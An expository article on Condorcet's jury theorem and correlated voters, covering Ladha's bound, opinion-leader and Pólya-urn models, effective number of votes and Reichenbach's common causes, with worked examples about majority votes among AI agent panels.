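# Jury theorems for correlated voters and what they imply for majority votes among AI agents

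## Condorcet's jury theorem and its two assumptions

A jury theorem is a mathematical result about how a group's chance of deciding correctly depends on its number of voters. People first studied this question for courts and electorates, and now study it for software too. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's files proposes to delete a folder of old backups. Three other agents each vote "safe" or "unsafe", and the deletion goes ahead only if at least two vote "safe". Each of the three judges such cases correctly 60 percent of the time. The question is whether this panel is more reliable than a single agent, and whether a panel of a hundred would be more reliable still. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory used a similar vote for *AgentDoG* (2026), a safety monitor for AI agents. Four different models each judged whether a record of an agent's behaviour was safe. The majority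 verdict stood, and ties went to humans.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, gave the first answer to such questions in a 1785 essay on majority decisions. Swetz and Barnett, writing for the Mathematical Association of America, call the essay a pioneering use of probability theory on social questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, scholars largely forgot the theorem after Condorcet's death, until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958.

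### The theorem and its arithmetic

Suppose an odd number *n* of voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, called the voter's competence, and *p* is greater than one half. The voters are also independent, meaning that whether one of them is right has no bearing on the chance that another is. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases with *n* and approaches 1 as *n* grows without limit.

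The exact probability is a binomial sum:

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right: the number of ways to choose those *k* voters, times the probability that they are right and the rest wrong. The sum runs over every *k* that makes a majority. For the three agents with competence 0.6, two are right and one wrong with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Together that makes 0.648, a little better than one agent's 0.6. Larger groups gain more, at a pace that depends heavily on competence:

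| Competence | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.988 | above 0.9999 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the majority nears certainty quickly as voters are added, even when each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. That seems overstated for voters who are right 51 percent of the time, since it takes nearly 7,000 of them for the majority to be right 95 percent of the time.

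The restriction to odd *n* avoids ties. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that if a fair coin breaks ties, an even-sized group is exactly as reliable as the odd-sized group with one fewer voter, so adding a fourth voter to a group of three does not improve its accuracy. Ties can instead be sent to a human. Four independent models with competence 0.6 would tie in about 35 percent of cases, and their majority would be right in about 73 percent of the rest.

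The theorem holds because independent voters of equal competence *p* behave like repeated tosses of one coin that favours the correct answer. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches *p* as the number of voters *n* grows. The standard deviation of this share, its typical distance from *p*, is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). With competence 0.6 and 11 voters, the standard deviation is about 0.15, so the share of correct votes often falls below one half. With 101 voters it is about 0.05, and the share would have to fall two standard deviations below its average for the correct side to lose the majority. With 1,001 voters, it would have to fall more than six standard deviations.

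This argument covers the limit. It does not by itself show that each enlargement along the way helps, and for that Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof. Add two voters to a group of *n* = 2*m* + 1. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the existing vote hangs on a single voter. Either the correct answer was one vote short and both newcomers are right, which rescues the decision, or it was one vote ahead and both newcomers are wrong, which spoils it. The difference between the two probabilities is the gain:

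$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{2m+1}{m}\, p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m+1}(2p-1)$$

Every factor is positive as long as *p* exceeds one half, so adding two voters makes the majority more accurate. For example, when *p* = 0.6 and a group grows from one agent to three, the two new agents correct a wrong decision with probability 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144 and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the rise in accuracy from 0.6 to 0.648. When *p* is below one half, the last factor is negative, and each added pair of voters makes the majority less accurate.

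### Two conclusions

In *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter reviewing the field, Dietrich and Spiekermann name the theorem's two conclusions. The growing-reliability thesis is that larger groups are more likely to choose correctly than smaller groups or single individuals. The infallibility thesis is that the probability of a correct choice approaches 1 as the group grows.

Condorcet's conditions guarantee both growing reliability and near-certainty in large groups, but a small change in the conditions can keep one and lose the other. If competence differs among voters, adding voters can make the group less reliable. For example, when two agents that are right 60 percent of the time join one that is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time. Yet if every voter's competence stays above some fixed level greater than one half, the majority still approaches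 certainty as the group grows. Without that floor, if each new voter is closer to a coin toss than the last, the majority's reliability can fall towards one half.

Dietrich and Spiekermann want to keep the thesis of growing reliability and discard that of infallibility. They think infallibility is false in almost all real applications and has misled readers. Some came to believe it, while others concluded that something must be wrong with jury theorems in general. A panel of three or five AI models relies only on growing reliability. The limit of very many votes matters more in practice when votes are easy to collect, as when a program asks one model the same question a thousand times.

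### Two assumptions

*Bridging Dependence (2026)*, a paper on measuring how voters depend on one another, lists five assumptions behind the classical theorem. Two set up the vote, in which everyone chooses exactly one of two options. Two more make up the competence assumption, that voters are equally competent and are right more often than wrong, and the fifth is independence.

The theorem's independence assumption concerns correctness events, where a voter's correctness event is the event that their vote is correct. The votes themselves need not be independent, and among competent voters they will not be. Suppose half of all proposed deletions are safe and two agents, each with competence 0.6, make their mistakes independently. Their votes will match 52 percent of the time, slightly more often than two coin flips would, because each agent's vote is correlated with whether the deletion is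 safe. This agreement is consistent with the independence assumption. The assumption is violated when the agents are right, or wrong, on the same cases more often than their competence alone would produce.

Pairwise correlation measures this. It is the correlation coefficient between two voters' correctness events, and for voters of equal competence it equals

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both correct}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

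Suppose two agents each have competence 0.6. If they vote independently, both are right in 36 percent of cases and their correlation *r* is 0. If both are right in 48 percent of cases, *r* is 0.5. If both are right in 60 percent of cases, *r* is 1 and they always succeed and fail together, so consulting the second agent adds nothing. A majority vote among a hundred such copies would still be right in exactly 60 percent of cases.

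Between these extremes, the coefficient helps predict majority accuracy but does not determine it. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of three advisers in which all three are right 50 percent of the time, exactly two are right 30 percent of the time, and none is right 20 percent of the time. Each adviser's competence is 0.7, and the pairwise correlation is high, at about 0.52. Yet the majority is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for three independent advisers of the same competence. The example is contrived, since two advisers are never wrong while the third is right, but it shows that positive correlation does not always lower majority accuracy.

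Voters can violate the independence assumption without communicating, because anything that influences several of them at once, such as the same misleading evidence, can make them err together.

### A correct answer that the vote does not create

Apart from its two assumptions, the theorem needs a correct answer for the voters to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the choice of group, its discussions and its way of counting votes must have no effect on which answer is correct. The backup folder meets this requirement because whether it holds the only copy of something the company needs does not depend on what the agents decide. If the company had defined "safe" to mean "approved by the panel", the panel could never be wrong, and its perfect record would not be evidence about the folder.

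Questions of value, such as whether a reply is too harsh to send or whether a hiring rule is fair, are harder. Critics of jury theorems, including Black, have doubted that such questions have correct answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this largely depends on how the question is worded. If British voters are asked whether they prefer to stay in the European Union, their answers express preferences. If they are asked whether membership is better for the United Kingdom, there is arguably a fact of the matter. The 2016 referendum asked whether the country "should" remain, which could be either kind of question, depending on what "should" means and on one's view of ethics. Dietrich and Spiekermann also discuss a middle position, on which the correct answer is whatever most members of the group truly prefer. Voters can be mistaken about that, and even about their own preferences.

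One can also reply to the critics while granting the constructivist view that people make moral standards rather than discover them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a standard still suits jury theorems if society constructed it before the group decides. Likewise, if the company writes down beforehand which deletions count as unsafe, the agents can be right or wrong about whether a given deletion falls under the rule, and the theorem applies.

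This seems correct, but the majority is then reliable only at applying the written standard, and a large panel could apply a bad standard almost flawlessly. The standard can also be too vague. If one agent takes "safe" to mean safe for the company and another takes it to mean safe for the company's customers, they are answering different questions, and their vote total has no definite meaning. Sasahara and colleagues say that whether two drugs interact has a true answer, whereas the fairness of a policy is typically a normative matter. They add that deciding which questions are of which kind is itself a task of governance, and that people should not leave it to an AI system alone.

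### How AI systems vote

A single language model can act as a jury if it is asked the same question repeatedly. It picks its words partly at random, so its answers vary, and the system returns the most common one. This method is called self-consistency, and *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices (2026)* describes it as one of the most widely used techniques for improving a model's answers without retraining it. When the answers are numbers or short texts, there may be dozens of different ones, and none may get more than half of the votes. The answer with the most votes then wins by plurality. Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the infallibility conclusion to plurality voting in 2001. Competence need not exceed one half in this case, as long as each voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. For example, a model that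 gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time, and seven different wrong answers 10 percent of the time each, will almost certainly be right by plurality if it is sampled often enough. If a single wrong answer instead comes up 40 percent of the time, more sampling makes the system almost certain to return that wrong answer.

Panels of different models are the closest counterpart to a human jury. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, describe the growing use of such panels to check facts, review code and judge the output of other models. They treat simple majority as one of a family of rules that accept a proposal when at least *k* of *n* members approve. A company that worries more about losing backups than about running out of disk space, for example, might well require a unanimous vote to delete them.

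In teams of AI agents, the voters communicate before they vote. *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing (2025)* describes a team that tests software. Each agent studies a screenshot and proposes the next action on its own, then reads the others' proposals and may reconsider. The final vote weights each agent by its stated confidence, so one very confident agent can override several hesitant ones. By then the agents have influenced one another directly, unlike repeated samples of one model.

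Builders of such systems cite Condorcet's theorem even where they know that an assumption fails. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government (2026)* combines three AI classifiers that identify who is speaking at city council meetings. All three use the same underlying model with different inputs, and the paper acknowledges that this violates independence. The classifiers are individually 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 percent accurate, and their majority vote is 87.7 percent accurate. The paper describes this result as consistent with Condorcet's prediction under weak positive correlation. But the vote is only one percentage point more accurate than the best classifier, whereas a vote among three independent classifiers with the same accuracies would reach about 94.3 percent, a gain of more than seven points. The correlation therefore looks stronger than "weak", either because the shared model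 makes the same mistakes whatever its inputs or because some recordings are too difficult for all three classifiers.

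## Correlated votes and Ladha's bound

We need a theorem that accounts for the correlation between voters to predict how much accuracy a panel such as the three council-meeting classifiers will gain from voting. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991) provides such a theorem. It was a working paper from Washington University in St. Louis and became a journal article in 1992. Ladha's theorem gives a lower bound on the majority's accuracy using only the voters' competences and the correlations between pairs of them.

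### Deriving the bound

Let *S* be the number of correct votes in a group of *n* voters, with *n* odd. If the voters' average competence is $\bar p$, then *S* averages $n\bar p$, and the majority is right whenever *S* exceeds *n*/2. The gap between these two numbers is

$$d = n\left(\bar p - \tfrac12\right)$$

With 101 voters and an average competence of 0.7, the average number of correct votes, *S*, is 70.7. This is *d* = 20.2 more than half the number of voters, so the majority is wrong only if *S* falls at least *d* below its average.

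How often that happens depends on how much *S* varies from question to question. Its variance, the average squared distance from its mean, is

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(i,j)$$

The first sum is what the variance would be if the voters were independent, and the second contains the covariances. The covariance of two voters is the probability that both are right minus the product of their competences. If both have competence *p*, it equals *rp*(1−*p*), where *r* is their correlation. Weak correlations add up because a group of 101 voters contains 5,050 pairs. At competence 0.7, the first sum is about 21, while a correlation of only 0.05 in every pair makes the second sum about 106.

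Now let *Y* be the shortfall, $n\bar p - S$. It has mean 0 and variance σ², and the majority is wrong only if *Y* is at least *d*. Pick any positive number *t*. Whenever *Y* ≥ *d*, it is also true that (*Y*+*t*)² ≥ (*d*+*t*)². The quantity (*Y*+*t*)² is never negative and has mean σ²+*t*². By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level. Hence

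$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le \frac{\sigma^2+t^2}{(d+t)^2}$$

This holds for every *t*, so one may choose the *t* that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is σ²/*d*. The right-hand side then becomes σ²/(σ²+*d*²), and subtracting it from 1 gives the bound:

$$P(\text{majority correct}) \ge \frac{d^2}{\sigma^2+d^2}$$

*More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) states Ladha's theorem in this form. The theorem requires an average competence above one half, so that *d* is positive. It is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality (Cantelli's inequality) applied to the number of correct votes. *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury* (Peleg and Zamir, 2010) uses the more familiar two-sided inequality, which gives the weaker bound 1 − σ²/*d*² because it also counts the harmless cases in which *S* lies far above its average. The difference does not matter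 for that paper's purpose, which is to study the limit of very large groups.

### How much correlation the bound allows

Suppose all voters have competence *p* and every pair has correlation *r*. Then σ² equals *np*(1−*p*)(1+(*n*−1)*r*). Dividing *d*² and σ² by *n*² and letting *n* grow gives the bound for large groups:

$$\frac{(p-\frac12)^2}{(p-\frac12)^2+p(1-p)\,r}$$

With competence 0.7 and a correlation of 0.05, Ladha's bound implies that a large group is right at least 79 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, the bound drops to 33 percent. This is useless because a single voter is right 70 percent of the time, and because a group with competence 0.7 is right at least 40 percent of the time whatever its correlations are. This floor holds because voters are wrong 30 percent of the time on average, and at least half of the votes on a question must be wrong for the majority to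 be wrong, so the majority can be wrong on at most 60 percent of questions. Ladha's bound falls below the floor once the correlation *r* exceeds about 0.29.

The comparison with a single voter gives a stricter limit. Setting the large-group bound equal to *p* and solving for *r* shows that the bound guarantees a majority at least as accurate as one voter only while

$$r \le \left(1-\frac{1}{2p}\right)^2$$

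The limit on correlation is 0.028 at competence 0.6, 0.082 at 0.7 and 0.20 at 0.9, so it is strictest for weak voters, who have the most to gain from voting. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) similarly describes Ladha's own conditions as combining average competence with overall dependence, and says that the majority outperforms the average voter when they hold.

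A correlation of 0.082 is small. Two voters with competence 0.7 are both right on 49 percent of questions if they are independent, and on 50.7 percent if their correlation is at the limit. A company testing one pair of agents would need nearly 600 questions to distinguish that correlation from zero with the usual 95 percent confidence.

The bound is also of little use for small panels, even when the voters are independent. For three independent voters with competence 0.7 it gives 0.36, although their majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. The bound does not reach 0.7, the accuracy of a single voter, until the panel has 13 of them. For 101 independent voters with competence 0.6 it gives 0.81, while the true figure is 0.98. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every possible pattern of votes with the given competences and covariances. The condition on *r* is therefore sufficient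 but not necessary, so a group that violates it may still do much better than its members.

### When everyone listens to the same leader

For some patterns, however, one cannot improve the bound. Boland, Proschan and Tong described such a pattern in 1989, in a model that *Bridging Dependence* translates into correlations. An opinion leader, who does not vote, forms a view on each question and is right with probability *p*. Each voter copies the leader with probability *c* and otherwise relies on a private judgement, which is also right with probability *p*. The leader could be a search result that all the agents on a panel have read.

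Every voter still has competence *p*, since both sources are equally good. Each voter is right with probability *c* + (1−*c*)*p* when the leader is right and (1−*c*)*p* when the leader is wrong, a difference of *c*. Any two voters are correlated only because both sometimes follow the leader, so their covariance is *c*²*p*(1−*p*) and their correlation is *c*². For example, two agents that each follow the leader three times in ten have a correlation of only 0.09.

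A very large group's decision now depends on the voters' accuracy when the leader is wrong, which is (1−*c*)*p*. If this is above one half, the majority is almost certainly right whether or not the leader is. If it is below one half, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is. The threshold is *c* = 1 − 1/(2*p*), which is 0.286 for competence 0.7. The corresponding correlation is 0.286², or 0.082, exactly the limit from Ladha's bound.

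| Chance of copying the leader | Correlation | Ladha's bound, large group | Actual accuracy, large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.95 | near 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.83 | near 1 |
| 0.28 | 0.078 | 0.71 | near 1 |
| 0.29 | 0.084 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Just above the switch, the actual accuracy and the bound nearly coincide, and no better general guarantee is possible there. This is because the proof uses Cantelli's inequality, which is exact for a quantity that takes only two values, one of them at the threshold. At the switch, the share of correct votes is close to one half whenever the leader is wrong and close to 79 percent whenever the leader is right. A slight increase in *c* then makes the majority wrong in all the close votes. In the upper rows of the table, the bound is far below the actual accuracy.

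The coincidence at 0.082 requires a leader exactly as competent as the voters. If their competence differs, the switch stays at the same *c*, because it depends only on the voters' private judgement, but above it the majority is as reliable as the leader. When *c* = 0.3, private competence is 0.7 and the leader is right 90 percent of the time, individual votes are right 76 percent of the time and the majority of a large group 90 percent. If the leader guesses instead, individual votes are right 64 percent of the time and the majority 50 percent, so voting makes the outcome worse. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, notes that the philosopher David Estlund had already found conditions under which opinion leaders improve a majority's reliability.

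*Bridging Dependence* also covers questions with several possible answers, where voters may approve more than one and the answer with the most approvals wins. If Δ is the correct answer's average lead over its closest rival in voters' private probabilities of approval, a large group is almost certain to be right as long as *c* stays below Δ/(1+Δ). With two answers and competence 0.7, Δ is 0.4 and the limit is again 0.286. The paper gives an example with 100 voters, five answers, a Δ of 0.3, a leader who is right half the time, and a 10 percent chance that a voter copies the leader. The guaranteed accuracy is only 0.48, but the guarantee improves exponentially with group size and exceeds 0.99 for 500 voters.

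### Which large groups approach certainty

Condorcet's conclusion that a large enough group is almost certainly right still holds for correlated voters if the correlation fades as the group grows. This follows from Ladha's bound. If average competence stays above one half by some fixed amount, *d*² grows in proportion to *n*². The sum of the individual voters' variances grows only in proportion to *n*, but the number of pairs of voters also grows roughly in proportion to *n*². So the bound approaches 1 if the average covariance between voters tends to zero or is negative.

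Pivato generalises this condition to a large class of voting rules, including plurality voting and the averaging of numerical estimates, and asks which societies meet it. Suppose each voter's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of 50 acquaintances and are uncorrelated with everyone else's. In a group of 101 voters, half of all pairs are acquainted and the average correlation is 0.25. In a group of 100,001 it is 0.00025. Pivato proves that the condition still holds if the average number of acquaintances grows with the group, provided it grows more slowly than the group does. Discussion among the voters also does no harm in the limit, as long as no individual is too influential.

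The condition fails if any two voters have a fixed chance of being acquainted, because each voter's number of acquaintances then grows in proportion to the group. It also fails when voters follow an opinion leader, because the covariance between any two votes stays at *c*²*p*(1−*p*) however many voters join. A misleading document read by a thousand agents has the same effect as an opinion leader.

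Yet a majority vote can be reliable even when the condition fails, as the leader model shows for small *c*. Peleg and Zamir construct a more extreme example by alternating voters who are always right with voters who are perfect copies of one another. If the group begins with two infallible voters, infallible voters hold a majority at every size, so the decision is always correct. If the copies are right 40 percent of the time, average competence tends to 0.7 and average covariance to 0.06 as the group grows.

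Peleg and Zamir also prove a limit to such exceptions. If a majority is almost always right, the share of correct votes almost always lies between one half and 1. A quantity in this range with a mean of 0.7 has a variance of at most (0.7 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06. For voters of equal competence in a large group, the variance of the share is about *rp*(1−*p*), so *r* can be at most 0.06/0.21, or 0.286. In general, *r* can be at most 1 − 1/(2*p*). A large group with competence 0.7 and a lasting correlation above 0.286 therefore cannot approach certainty, whatever the pattern of its votes. If the lasting correlation is between zero and 0.286, whether the group approaches certainty depends on that pattern.

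*Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors* (Berg, 1993) and *Information Pooling Through Majority-Rule Voting* (Ladha, 1991; journal article 1995) model this dependence with urns, to represent opinions that spread from voter to voter. Each voter draws a ball marked "right" or "wrong" from an urn and votes accordingly. In one version, the voters keep the balls they draw. Each "right" ball removed makes the next draw slightly less likely to be "right", so the votes are slightly negatively correlated, and the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the group and its urn grow.

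In the other version, Pólya's urn, each voter returns the ball and adds a new one with the same mark. If the urn starts with seven "right" balls and three "wrong" ones, the first voter is right with probability 0.7. The second is right with probability 8/11 if the first was right, and 7/11 otherwise. Before any draws, every voter has competence 0.7, and every pair has correlation 1/11, about 0.09. As the draws continue, the share of "right" balls settles at a level that depends heavily on the first few draws. It settles above one half with probability 0.91, so the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 0.91 as the group grows. Pivato reports that Berg and Ladha showed in general that, under Pólya's urn, the group is more reliable than an individual but its accuracy does not approach certainty.

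The correlation in this urn is 1/11, which is above Ladha's limit of 0.082. His lower bound on the majority's accuracy is only 68 percent, yet the majority is right 91 percent of the time. When an opinion leader produces the same correlation among voters of the same competence, the majority in a large group is right only 70 percent of the time.

### Negative correlation and free speech

Two voters are negatively correlated when each is more likely to be right if the other is wrong. Suppose exactly one of three agents is wrong on 90 percent of questions, each equally often, and all three are right on the other 10 percent. Each agent then has competence 0.7, and the correlation between any two is −0.43. Their majority is always right, while a majority of three independent agents with the same competence is right 78.4 percent of the time.

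Negative covariances reduce σ² and so raise Ladha's bound, but they do not always raise the group's accuracy, although Arrhenius and Markström write that the more negative the correlations are, the better for accuracy. Suppose three agents are all right together 35 percent of the time, exactly two are right 40 percent of the time, and exactly one is right 25 percent of the time. The correlation is slightly negative, at −0.03, but the majority is right only 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for three independent agents with the same individual accuracy of 70 percent.

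Arrhenius and Markström also give an example that seems to be mistaken. In a group with an odd number of voters, exactly (*n*+1)/2 are right on every question, and chance determines which ones. The majority is then always correct, and they say that Ladha's bound still goes to zero as the group grows. But the number of correct votes never varies, so σ² is zero and the bound equals 1. Negative correlation makes the bound exact here, even though each voter's competence is barely above one half.

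Large groups cannot have much negative correlation on average. Because σ² cannot be negative, the average correlation among *n* voters of equal competence is at least −1/(*n*−1). This minimum is −0.5 for three voters and −0.01 for 101. Pivato writes that there is no such thing as "too much" anticorrelation for epistemic democracy, the view that values voting for its ability to find correct answers. In a large electorate, negatively correlated errors help mostly by offsetting positive correlations elsewhere.

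According to Pivato, Ladha based an argument for free speech on this effect. Citizens who all get their information from one source will be wrong together when that source is wrong. If they hear varied and opposing sources, their mistakes are more likely to differ, and the majority is more likely to be right. Braha and de Aguiar add that, in Ladha's analysis, negative dependence between groups of voters can improve the majority's decision even when some voters are poorly informed. Pivato sees the same principle in trials where two opposing sides argue before a jury, and in debates between political parties.

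The argument is sound about correlation, but sources also affect competence. Suppose a more varied press lowers the correlation between voters from 0.1 to 0.03 but also spreads some falsehoods, so that competence falls from 0.7 to 0.65. Ladha's bound for a large electorate still rises, from 0.66 to 0.77. If competence falls to 0.6 instead, the bound drops to 0.58, so the electorate's guaranteed accuracy is lower than before. A defence of free speech on these grounds therefore needs evidence about how well people judge amid conflicting claims.

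Pivato acknowledges a further difficulty, which is that members of the same party tend to make the same mistakes. If two equally large parties have a correlation of 0.3 within each and −0.1 between them, the average correlation is about 0.1, because about half of all pairs of voters belong to the same party. This is still above the limit for a competence of 0.7. The correlation between the parties would have to be −0.2 to bring the average down to 0.05.

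### The effective number of votes

A single figure can express how much correlation costs a group. The share of correct votes among *n* independent voters of competence *p* has variance *p*(1−*p*)/*n*. With an average correlation *r*, the variance is *p*(1−*p*)(1+(*n*−1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

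This is *n* when *r* is 0, and it is 1 when *r* is 1. For any positive *r*, it never exceeds 1/*r*, however large the group.

| Correlation | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.082 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The last row is discouraging for a company that pays for every agent it consults. At a correlation of 0.39, enlarging a panel from three agents to 101 adds less than one effective vote. At 0.05, the same enlargement adds 14, though most of the benefit comes from the first agents added. Lowering the correlation then helps more than adding agents, because halving *r* doubles the ceiling on effective votes.

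Ladha's bound for correlated voters is the bound for independent voters with *n* replaced by the effective number of votes. At competence 0.7, the bound reaches the accuracy of one voter when there are 12.25 effective votes. This requires at least 13 independent voters or, in a very large group, a correlation of at most 0.082.

Braha and de Aguiar use the idea to explain why the shape of a social network matters. In their simulations, a few leaders, some right and some wrong, never change their minds. The other voters start out uninformed and repeatedly consult a random contact or leader, either copying that view or adopting the opposite one. In networks dominated by a few highly connected voters, votes become strongly correlated and the majority is less accurate. In ring-shaped networks, where voters mostly influence their neighbours, the effective number of votes is higher and the majority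 is more accurate. Discussion in this model can also make the majority less accurate than if voters had listened only to the leaders. However, the voters have no private knowledge to share, so the result does not show what happens when discussion brings out new evidence.

Groups with the same effective number of votes can differ in accuracy, so this number should not be read as the size of an equally accurate independent group. With a correlation of 1/11, Pólya's urn and the opinion leader both have a ceiling of 11 effective votes. Eleven independent voters with competence 0.7 are right 92 percent of the time. The urn's majority is right 91 percent of the time, but the leader's majority is right only 70 percent of the time. Two groups can have the same variance even though one of them falls just short of a correct majority much more often.

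A more serious omission is that the effective number measures variance but not which way the voters lean. If the urn starts with three "right" balls and seven "wrong" ones, the correlation is still 1/11 and the ceiling is still 11 effective votes. But each voter is right 30 percent of the time, and the majority of a very large group is right only 9 percent of the time. Correlation helps here, because the majority of a large independent group with competence 0.3 would almost never be right.

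Li and Hai prove a related result for committees that accept or reject proposals. Adding a little correlation to independent votes makes majority acceptance less likely if each member has a probability above one half of accepting the proposal, and more likely if that probability is below one half. When members lean towards accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, correlation therefore makes the committee more likely to reject good proposals and to accept bad ones. When members lean towards accepting a bad proposal, the same correlation makes the committee somewhat less likely to accept it, so replacing them with more independent members of the same competence would make the mistake more likely.

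## Common causes and the four kinds of independence

Ladha's bound takes the correlations between voters as given, whatever their source. The source matters, because groups with equal correlations can differ greatly in how reliable their majorities become. Direct influence is one source, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that votes can be correlated even in a secret ballot, where no vote affects another.

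### Correlation without contact

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach explained such correlations in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. According to his common cause principle, if two events occur together more often than they would by chance and neither causes the other, they share an earlier cause and are independent once we hold that cause fixed.

Reichenbach's own example was a travelling theatre troupe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) supplies numbers for it. The leading man and the leading lady eat at the same restaurants, and the food is tainted on 10 percent of evenings. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those evenings and 0.1 on the others. Each is ill on 17 percent of evenings overall, and both are ill on 7.3 percent. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on only 2.9 percent;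 the correlation is 0.31. Yet both fall ill on 64 percent of evenings with tainted food (exactly 0.8²) and on 1 percent of other evenings (exactly 0.1²), so their illnesses are independent once the state of the food is given. The leading man's illness is evidence about the food, but someone who already knows whether the food was tainted learns nothing more from it about the leading lady.

The same arithmetic applies to two AI agents that read the same log file, where a corrupted log causes errors as tainted food causes illnesses. The encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems lists other common causes of votes. Voters may sit in the same noisy or overheated room, or share a language, concepts or methods that shape how they think. Shared training data shapes AI models in a similar way. Votes with common causes are usually positively correlated, because one correct vote is a sign that the evidence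 is good and the circumstances favourable, which makes other correct votes more likely.

If votes have several common causes, one must hold all of them fixed at once. If two agents share a log file and a misleading instruction, holding only the log fixed leaves their votes correlated through the instruction.

Philosophers dispute whether the principle holds without exception. Nancy Cartwright imagines a factory process that produces a chemical 80 percent of the time, by pure chance, and releases a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. Starting the process causes both, but once it has started they occur together 80 percent of the time, rather than the 64 percent expected if they were independent. Clark Glymour replies that no such factory exists. Correlations between entangled quantum particles are harder to dismiss, but they have little bearing on juries.

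A measured correlation between voters need not come from a common cause. In Elliott Sober's example, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values of one accompany high values of the other without any common cause. Likewise, suppose two agents improve for unrelated reasons, each from 60 percent accuracy in the first half of a year to 80 percent in the second. Their records for the whole year show a correlation of about 0.05, even if their errors were independent within each half.

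### From votes to correct votes

In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) use the common cause principle to distinguish four conditions that people conflate when they call votes independent. Their causal graphs have an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and contain no cycles. The four conditions differ in what is held fixed. All of them concern the votes, and whether they also make the correctness events independent is a separate question.

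Unconditional independence requires that, with nothing held fixed, one person's vote carry no information about anyone else's. Competent jurors normally violate this because their votes all depend on whether the defendant is guilty. The correct answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call the state of the world, is therefore a common cause of the votes. In the simplest graph, an arrow runs from it to each vote.

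State-conditional independence therefore requires the votes to be independent given the correct answer. Most modern statements of Condorcet's theorem use this condition. It allows for the fact that one answer is often easier to recognise than the other, a complication Dietrich and Spiekermann raise in their handbook chapter. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and each juror judges 90 percent of the guilty and 60 percent of the innocent correctly. Each juror's competence is then 0.75, and the correlation between two jurors' being correct is 0.12, even if they vote independently in each kind of case. That is just above the 0.11 at which Ladha's bound stops guaranteeing that a large majority beats a single voter. Yet a large jury is almost certain to be right, because its members are right more often than not about both the guilty and the innocent.

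The weather can break state-conditional independence. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, sunshine inclines jurors to see the good in a defendant, so the graph has arrows from both the weather and the correct answer to every vote. Suppose the defendant is innocent, half of all days are sunny, and each juror votes "innocent" with probability 80 percent on sunny days and 60 percent on dull ones. A juror then votes "innocent" 70 percent of the time overall, but 71.4 percent of the time when another juror has done so, because the other vote is evidence that the day is sunny. The effect is small here, but it would be large if the common cause were a convincing false witness.

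The solution is to hold every common cause fixed, which gives common-cause-conditional independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider this perhaps the easiest of the four kinds to justify, since it follows directly from Reichenbach's principle. Influences on a single voter, such as a bad night's sleep, need not be held fixed, because they do not link one vote to another.

The correctness events can still be dependent under this condition. In a poisoning case, for example, the jurors learn that the defendant bought cyanide before the death. The purchase influences their votes and also made the murder possible, so arrows run from the purchase to each vote and to the defendant's guilt. No arrow runs from guilt to the votes, so guilt is not a common cause of them. Common-cause-conditional independence therefore requires holding the purchase fixed, but not guilt.

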